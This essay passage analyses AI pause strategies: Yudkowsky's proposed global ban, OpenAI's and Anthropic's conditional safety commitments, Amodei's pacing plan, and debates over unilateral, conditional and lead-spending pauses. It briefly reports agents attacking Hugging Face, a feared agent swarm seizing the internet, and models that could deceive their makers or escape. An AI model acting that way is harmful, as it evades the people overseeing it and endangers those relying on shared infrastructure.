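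Yudkowsky made the change public in an essay for *Time* magazine in March 2023. He called for governments to shut down the large computing clusters used to train AI, to make no exception for their own armed forces, and to stop the work from moving elsewhere. He accepted that governments might have to destroy a data centre that broke the ban. He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argued for a worldwide ban again in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

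He still thought that waiting was essential and that nobody could wait while others were free to build. But *AGI Ruin* had described a pivotal act as a task for a system that no one was on course to align, and no one could safely use an unaligned system to stop the others. A ban has to come before anybody builds such a system, so it doesn't require anyone to trust one.

A ban also avoids his argument that people could not stop the other builders without powerful AI. He had reasoned that the other builders were opponents of about equal strength. That is true of rival companies, but not of a company and the government of the country where it keeps its computers. If the governments concerned agreed, they could enforce a ban with inspectors, export controls and police. A reader of Critch's post had noted that, in general, a plan that relies less on technical ability needs more political ability.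 A pivotal act would require an enormous amount from engineers and almost nothing from diplomats, whereas a ban would require the opposite.

A ban keeps more options open as well. Governments that had stopped AI development could allow it again if researchers learned how to make it safe. If they had been too cautious, the world would have gone years without AI's benefits but could still get them later. Many governments would share the decision, as Critch wanted, and they could debate it in public.

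Some of the objections to a pivotal act also apply to the ban. An authority able to find and close an AI project anywhere would have some of the powers of Bostrom's singleton. Enforcing the ban against a country that refused to join could mean war, and Rendall and colleagues' doubts about attacking a nuclear power would be just as serious. But an openly declared threat, which any country can avoid by obeying the same rule as everyone else, is less provocative than a company's secret plan. The hardest part is getting the ban adopted. By late 2026, the American government had shown no sign of wanting one, and China had only called for AI to remain under human control.

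Yudkowsky's warning about delay also applies to a ban on large clusters. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. If a dangerous system needs 100,000 chips today, the ban limits everyone to 1,000, and better methods halve the number needed each year, the limit would stop working in less than seven years. If governments also restricted research, so that the number halved only every three years, it would last about twenty. Research is much harder to police than chips, because inspectors can count the machines in a building but can't keep track of the ideas its staff share elsewhere.

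## Stopping alone, stopping on conditions, and spending a lead

An international ban would need governments to agree, and in late 2026 they were nowhere near agreeing. Meanwhile, a company that fears superintelligence has to decide what to do with its own researchers and computers. It could stop for a while and start again if nobody joined it, save its lead for a pause near the end, or just slow down. People who use the replacement argument often assume that the company can only go first or leave the matter to a rival, which is premise 4, that no third course does better.

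### Company promises that depend on rivals

Since at least 2018, AI companies have made promises that depend on what their rivals do. In its charter that year, OpenAI worried that the last stage of developing AGI would become a race with no time for precautions. It promised that if another project with good values and a concern for safety came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

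This promise resembles the replacement argument. If the goal is for a careful developer to go first, that developer need not be OpenAI, and each company that drops out reduces the number racing. But OpenAI would have to decide that a competitor was both ahead and careful enough, and people at AI companies rarely judge their rivals that favorably.

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards a dangerous model needs, so that it could relax those safeguards if another company released a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, to announce the adjustment, and to stay more protective than the rival.

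This makes some sense, since safeguards on one model achieve less when criminals can use another model that lacks them. But if every company had such a clause, the least careful one could lower everybody's standards. Suppose each company's safeguards block 95 per cent of attempts at misuse, and then a newcomer releases a model that blocks only 50 per cent. All the others could drop to 60 per cent and still be more careful than the newcomer.

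#### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. In February 2026, version 3 replaced this pledge with commitments that depend partly on other developers. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training.

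Critics complained that Anthropic had presented the earlier pledge as unconditional. Its wording was never quite unconditional, since a footnote to the 2024 version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, on the grounds that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. But few people read footnotes, and a company gains unearned trust if it lets the public believe its promise is firm.

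The change also weakens the pledge as a signal to rivals. A promise to pause is easy to keep until competition becomes intense. If a company drops the promise then, its competitors have no reason to take its next one seriously.

Under the new policy, Anthropic would delay development if it thought both that it was leading and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It makes sense for the leader to have this duty, but the top American companies are often within weeks of one another. If they all adopted the same rule, each could honestly believe that another company was leading and had the duty to delay.

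According to CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026), Anthropic said in June 2026 that a real pause would require several major companies in several countries, most notably the United States and China, to stop at the same time under rules that everyone could verify. This describes a stable pause well, but a company that waits for all of these conditions before doing anything has no part in bringing them about.

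### Amodei on pacing and pausing

In his essay that September, Dario Amodei set out a more active position and gave two reasons for slowing down now. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which he thought every frontier company should treat as its own failure. He feared that within six to 12 months, a group of agents with the same faults but greater abilities could take over the whole internet by infecting computers and controlling them remotely.

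He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when people first proposed one, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively. Trying to solve alignment with them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", so researchers could now make good use of extra time. But by the same reasoning, next year's models should be even more informative, and a developer could always find a reason to postpone its pause.

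His plan for pacing has three steps, which may overlap.

1. Companies give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic committed itself to this alone.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Some of this cooperation would be legally difficult without government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to check compliance.

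The only step Anthropic took alone is meant to let outsiders verify later promises. This makes it useful preparation for a joint slowdown, but it can't replace one because it doesn't slow anything down itself.

#### Why Amodei opposed a pause

In November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He said that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he believes building it safely is possible. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

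The point about authoritarian states is a version of the replacement argument, and it counts only against a pause that those states do not join. Delaying AI's benefits is a reason against any pause, and a stronger one the longer the pause lasts. Amodei feels the harm of delay personally, because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. The possibility of building AI safely is not a reason against pausing if extra time makes safety more likely, as Amodei thinks it does.

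The promise to stop is consistent with expecting rivals to continue regardless, because the replacement argument requires the careful developer's result to be better than the rival's. If nobody can build a safe superintelligence, Anthropic's would be no improvement, and the company would have no excuse for building one. The promise's weakness is that it depends on whether safe AI is possible in general. An executive can keep believing that it is without being able to show that the model now in training is safe.

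Amodei also thinks a company can influence others without stopping. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few recruits do this, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. This approach could work well for testing or security, which a company can adopt while still competing. It is less likely to spread a pause, because researchers who want to train the next large model may prefer an employer that is still training one.

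#### The statement of 6 December

A few days after the November essay, Amodei was more favourable to a pause, provided it was worldwide. The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026) quotes him as saying "yes, we should do it" about a "truly global, verifiable pause that included China". He especially doubted that countries could keep it going for long.

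He considered a global slowdown more realistic. In that scenario, AsiaOne reports, advanced democracies would introduce controls, including security and export measures that constrain China, while China would limit its own AI because of the threat it poses to the Communist Party. Each side would have its own reasons to slow down, so neither would have to trust the other. But neither could be sure the other's restraint would last. Chinese commentators already cite export controls as evidence that American talk of safety is really about containing China.

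On 8 December, a reporter asked Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry, about Amodei's comments. The News International reports that she called for "genuine multilateralism" and a global framework based on broad consensus to keep AI under control. She neither accepted nor ruled out a pause. A government that intended to race could have given the same answer as one that wanted to negotiate, so her reply is weak evidence either way.

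### Alexander's strategic case against SURA

Scott Alexander wants a global pause too, but he thinks it probably won't happen. He therefore asks how each tactic for achieving one would affect people's chances if it failed.

By Mowshowitz's account, Alexander argues that a global pause needs public awareness, informed politicians and technology for checking that everyone has stopped, while Plan C, the fallback, needs leading companies whose staff take alignment seriously. If those people resign and those companies stop, politicians may pay more attention, but the companies still in the race will be the ones that care least about alignment. Alexander considers this a very bad trade because he expects to need Plan C.

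The invented figures below show what the argument depends on. Suppose a global pause has a 10 per cent chance of happening and would lead to a good outcome 90 per cent of the time. If it does not happen, the outcome depends on Plan C. Suppose also that a campaign for SURA raises the chance of a global pause to 15 per cent but makes Plan C a fifth less likely to succeed.

| Chance of a good outcome | Plan C works 50% of the time | Plan C works 10% of the time |
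|---|---|---|
| Without the campaign | 54% | 18% |
| With the campaign | 48% | 20% |

The campaign does harm if Plan C has an even chance of working, because it damages a valuable plan. But if Plan C would almost certainly fail, the campaign can do little damage, and any increase in the chance of a global pause is worth having. Much of the dispute over SURA is therefore about how likely anyone is to align a superintelligence during a race.

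Alexander recognises this. In Mowshowitz's summary, he thinks SURA makes sense only if some combination of four assumptions holds: alignment is close to hopeless, at least under Plan C; racing is wrong in itself; racing uses up valuable time; and resignations help bring about a pause. He also thinks SURA makes a global pause less likely. If so, the campaign would do harm in both columns.

Mowshowitz agrees that a global pause may well fail and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he denies that every action has to favour one plan at the expense of the other. Warning the public, for example, could also persuade a company's staff to take alignment more seriously. He accepts that an extreme form of SURA might damage Plan C, but expects reasonable versions to help it on balance. He thinks the world should prepare for both plans, but doesn't think this means each person should, since one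 group can campaign for a pause while another works on alignment.

That reply works better for individuals than for companies. If one researcher in a thousand resigns from Anthropic, the company's lead will hardly change, and the publicity may matter more than the lost work. If Anthropic stops for good, it gives up its whole lead, and nobody can replace it quickly.

### What it means to spend a lead

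Spending a lead, or burning it, means using the time before rivals catch up to make AI safer instead of more capable. Under Plan C, safety-minded companies would do this together when AI was close to becoming dangerously superintelligent. According to Vitalik Buterin, a critic of the plan, they would release the result at the last moment before the other companies caught up.

Suppose a company is six months ahead of its only serious rival. It stops capability research for four months and moves its researchers and computers to alignment. The rival continues at its usual speed, so the company is two months ahead when it resumes capability research.

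The company may need the remaining two months as a reserve because leads are hard to measure, as the conflicting estimates for Kimi K3 showed. If the company was really only three months ahead, the rival would overtake it a month before the pause was due to end.

A lead can also shrink as AI speeds up research. If the rival's own AI made its researchers three times as fast, they could do six months' work in two. The company's alignment researchers might speed up just as much, which would make two months as useful to them as six are today. But capability research may be easier to speed up, because researchers can tell at once from a test score whether a new training method works, but have no equally good test for whether a model is deceiving its makers. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, doubts that researchers are just a year or two from aligning a superintelligence with high confidence,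 even with AI's help.

#### Whose lead it is

A single company may have almost no lead to spend. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous critic CA23 (2026) describes Anthropic's real strategy as racing to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, spending its lead on alignment, and then gambling on a pivotal act. CA23 considers this one of the few fully worked-out plans for making the world safe from AI, and thinks it might be the best one if the risk of misalignment were negligible. But on present evidence, CA23 expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead to spend.

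This is why Alexander wants safety-minded companies to pause together. Suppose companies A and B care about safety, while company C does not. A is two months ahead of B and six months ahead of C.

| What happens | Time before another company catches up with the leader |
|---|---|
| A pauses alone | 2 months, when B catches up |
| A and B pause together | 6 months, when C catches up |
| A closes down and B pauses | 4 months, when C catches up |
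| A and B both close down | None, because C leads |

An agreement between A and B triples the time available. The table also shows why Alexander objects to companies stopping for good. Closing A shortens the joint lead by two months, and closing both A and B leaves C in front with nobody to restrain it.

But B would find the agreement hard to keep, because after four months C, a careless company, overtakes it and takes its customers. A might have to offer B something in return, such as a share of A's profits or access to A's system. The two companies would be better off settling this before the critical moment, when investors and possibly their governments would be putting pressure on them.

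Somebody also has to recognise the critical moment. If the companies stop too early, they use up their lead studying models from which they cannot learn what they most need to know. If they stop too late, the system may already be able to deceive them or escape. Decker sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. If that is right, a pause in 2026 would use up the lead long before anyone needed it. If Amodei's forecast of a dangerous swarm within six to 12 months is right, companies that waited three years would stop far too late.

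### A pause that ends if nobody joins

Alexander defines SURA as stopping "with no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway". Irving replied that the better proposals have such a plan, and that Alexander was attacking a weak version of unilateral pauses, which Alexander admitted deep in his post.

In Irving's version, a leading company such as OpenAI or Anthropic halts all its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments, but resumes if nobody joins. During the halt, its researchers keep their jobs, working on alignment and products.

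Most of Alexander's objections assume that the company stops for good. Under a conditional pause, the company keeps its safety-minded staff together and continues to earn money from existing models. If the attempt fails, it loses some of its lead but can still take part in Plan C.

A company that paused would still lose some researchers to companies training larger models, and it might lose customers when a competitor released a better model. A company that used the pause mainly to improve its products would gain much less safety than one that used it for alignment, as in Gan's model.

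#### How likely the others must be to join

An invented example shows when the attempt is worthwhile. A company is two months ahead of its nearest rival. It could carry on and spend both months on alignment near the end, or pause for one month now and resume if nobody joins. If others join, they and the company all stop for another 12 months.

A month of safety work on today's models is probably worth less than a month close to superintelligence. If it is worth half as much, the choices compare as follows, measured in months of late safety work:

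- Carrying on is worth 2.
- Pausing is worth 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 if nobody joins.
- Pausing is worth 0.5 + 6 + 1 = 7.5 if others join.

The pause is the better choice if the chance that others join is above one in 12, or about 8 per cent. The company risks half a month to gain five and a half months, so pausing can be worthwhile even if its rivals probably won't join.

The result changes if early time is worth very little: if a month now is worth only a tenth of a month near the end, the chance has to be above 75 per cent. Amodei's view that current models are a rich source of insight therefore supports a conditional pause, though he draws a different conclusion from it. Someone who agrees with Decker that the danger is still years away should be much more reluctant to pause.

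#### Why the promise is hard to make

Irving argues that a company willing to pause outright would not necessarily be more willing to pause on conditions, even though it would be giving up less. To make a conditional pause, a company has to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and why, and companies tend not to act on such evidence.

Suppose Anthropic pauses for two months. OpenAI announces that it has stopped its largest training run but continues smaller experiments. Google delays a model, which it might have done anyway for commercial reasons. Meta refuses to take part. Unlike managers under a plain order to stop, Anthropic's managers now have to decide whether enough has changed to justify staying paused. They also have to guess whether Google would abandon its delay if Anthropic resumed.

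Irving would let the company define its own pause. Managers could name the teams and projects that stop without first negotiating a definition that fits every company, and the company would offer to work with others later on a stronger, common definition. This would probably get a pause started sooner, but a company could choose a definition that exempts its most important work. Amodei has not adopted Irving's plan, but his evaluators could help it by reporting whether the pause was genuine, if they had access to the company's staff and computers.

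#### Pausing first or promising to follow

Amodei's statement of 6 December is also conditional. He would support a pause if others, including China, took part, whereas Irving wants a company to pause first and continue the pause only if others join. If every developer took Amodei's position, they could all be sincere and still not stop, because each would be waiting for a joint pause that nobody had begun.

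A developer gives up less by promising to stop if others do than by stopping alone, and such a promise can still work if someone organises it. Governments often sign treaties that take effect only once enough countries have joined. Astral Codex Ten quotes David Krueger, a speaker at recent protests for an AI pause, who proposed that company leaders agree to a conditional pause first, then the United States and China, and then other countries. He pointed out that America never pauses alone under this plan. The same post quotes Yudkowsky, who wants major powers to say they are willing to halt, so that no country is disadvantaged by stopping.

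So some of the best-known campaigners for a pause do not ask for what Alexander criticises. Others do, and SURA is a fair name for their view. But refuting SURA does not establish premise 4, because a company that rejects it can still choose a conditional pause.

A conditional pause also gives a rival a better reason to cooperate than an unconditional one. If a company stops for good, its rival can race and still benefit from the company's restraint. But if the company will resume unless the rival joins the pause, the rival has to choose whether both stop or both race. The same threat to resume sustains the safe pace in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

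The threat to resume has no effect on a rival that wants to race anyway. It also fails if the rival doubts that the company will resume, or suspects that it is still training in secret.

### Pausing first, then negotiating with China

Lifland's plan applies a similar sequence to the United States as a whole, which would pause, negotiate with China, and resume slowly if talks fail. The pause would gain time and show China that the United States was serious. If the country resumed development, it would also look for ways to slow China down.

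A national pause avoids the main difficulty a single company faces. Every American company would stop at once, so none would lose customers or staff to a domestic competitor. The relevant lead would be the much longer one over China.

How slowly a company can resume work and still finish first can also be calculated. Suppose the leading American company is 12 months of full-speed work from superintelligence and the leading Chinese company is 18 months away. Without a pause, the American company can work at just over two-thirds of full speed and still finish first. If it pauses for four months of talks that fail, it still has 12 months of work left while the Chinese company has 14, so it must work at about 86 per cent of full speed. In both cases it finishes just before month 18, instead of in month 12 as it could have by working at full speed without a pause.

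The delay is about six months with or without a pause for talks, because a leader that insists on finishing first can't delay by more than its lead. The pause only moves some of that delay from the end to the beginning. If China learned a lot from American models, it would slow down during the pause, and the total delay would be longer.

The main drawback of failed talks, however, is that the six months might be spent on less useful work, because researchers would get their extra time on present models instead of on systems closer to superintelligence. The country would also need to set a deadline for the talks. If they dragged on for six months while China kept working, the whole lead would be gone and the country could no longer resume slowly.

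Lifland and Amodei disagree most about what slowing down at home can achieve. Amodei wrote in November that with the right choices, people can make the risks "very small", and he said little about international coordination. Lifland infers that Amodei thinks an American slowdown could be enough. Lifland expects to need far more time than the American lead provides, so he sees spending the lead only as a fallback if China refuses to coordinate.

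This disagreement affects how much a low chance of a deal matters. If an extra year would greatly reduce the risk, Amodei can accept failing to reach one. If a year is nowhere near enough, even a small chance of a long joint slowdown may be worth more than careful use of a short lead. Amodei's remark that China is very unlikely to join therefore does not by itself justify skipping the first step in Lifland's sequence. Amodei would also have to show that an early pause would do too much harm if talks failed.

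### How much time Anthropic's own steps would buy

In late November, Anthropic took two small steps on its own. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using new models to help build their successors. It also delayed a pretraining run, the first and largest stage of training a model, by six weeks, while other research continued.

The 14-day wait is a short version of a rule that Amodei wants governments to impose. He is worried about full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their successors without human intervention or understanding, and those successors do the same. AI companies have long used models for modest jobs such as writing code to filter data, so he wanted a clear line between such help and full automation. Under his proposal, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future models, and a government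 agency could extend the wait.

Lifland estimated how far each measure would delay later developments.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, and about 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every improved model from January 2027 | About 2 months to full automation of AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
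| Six-week delay to a pretraining run | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |

These figures are estimates from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. Each is the median of a wide range of possible results, so the true delay could be much longer or shorter. Lifland calls it generous to assume that companies would apply the longer wait to every small improvement, and thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the training delay.

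A 14-day wait delays progress by less than 14 days because researchers keep working with the old model. Suppose a new model would make research 20 per cent faster. During the wait, researchers do 14 days' work instead of the equivalent of 16.8. With the new model, they can make up the difference in about 2.3 days, so six such waits would delay progress by two weeks in total. If the new model doubled the speed of research, a single wait would delay progress by a full week. Waiting periods therefore have more effect as AI does more of the research, which is also when Amodei thinks they are most necessary.

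The training delay has less effect partly because it happens only once. Researchers can also use the six weeks to improve their methods before training begins. To slow progress much, a company would have to stop the research as well as the training run, as it would in the stricter version of Irving's pause.

Lifland still welcomes the 14-day wait, partly as practice. Anthropic will learn whether its engineers can work without its newest model for two weeks, and evaluators can learn how to check that the engineers aren't using it. Anthropic will also have to decide which models are different enough to count as new, since a company could avoid a loosely written rule by releasing many small improvements. Lifland would prefer a longer wait and a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. He thinks such a cap is more promising than Amodei's other idea, which is to block models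 that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. A regulator can measure computing power more easily than it can judge whether a model is safe.

Two to four weeks is a small fraction of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for, but it may still be a real sacrifice for Anthropic, whose lead is only about four weeks if CA23 is right. Anthropic probably could not take the 60- to 90-day wait alone without falling behind, which is why Amodei wants a law that would require its competitors to wait too.
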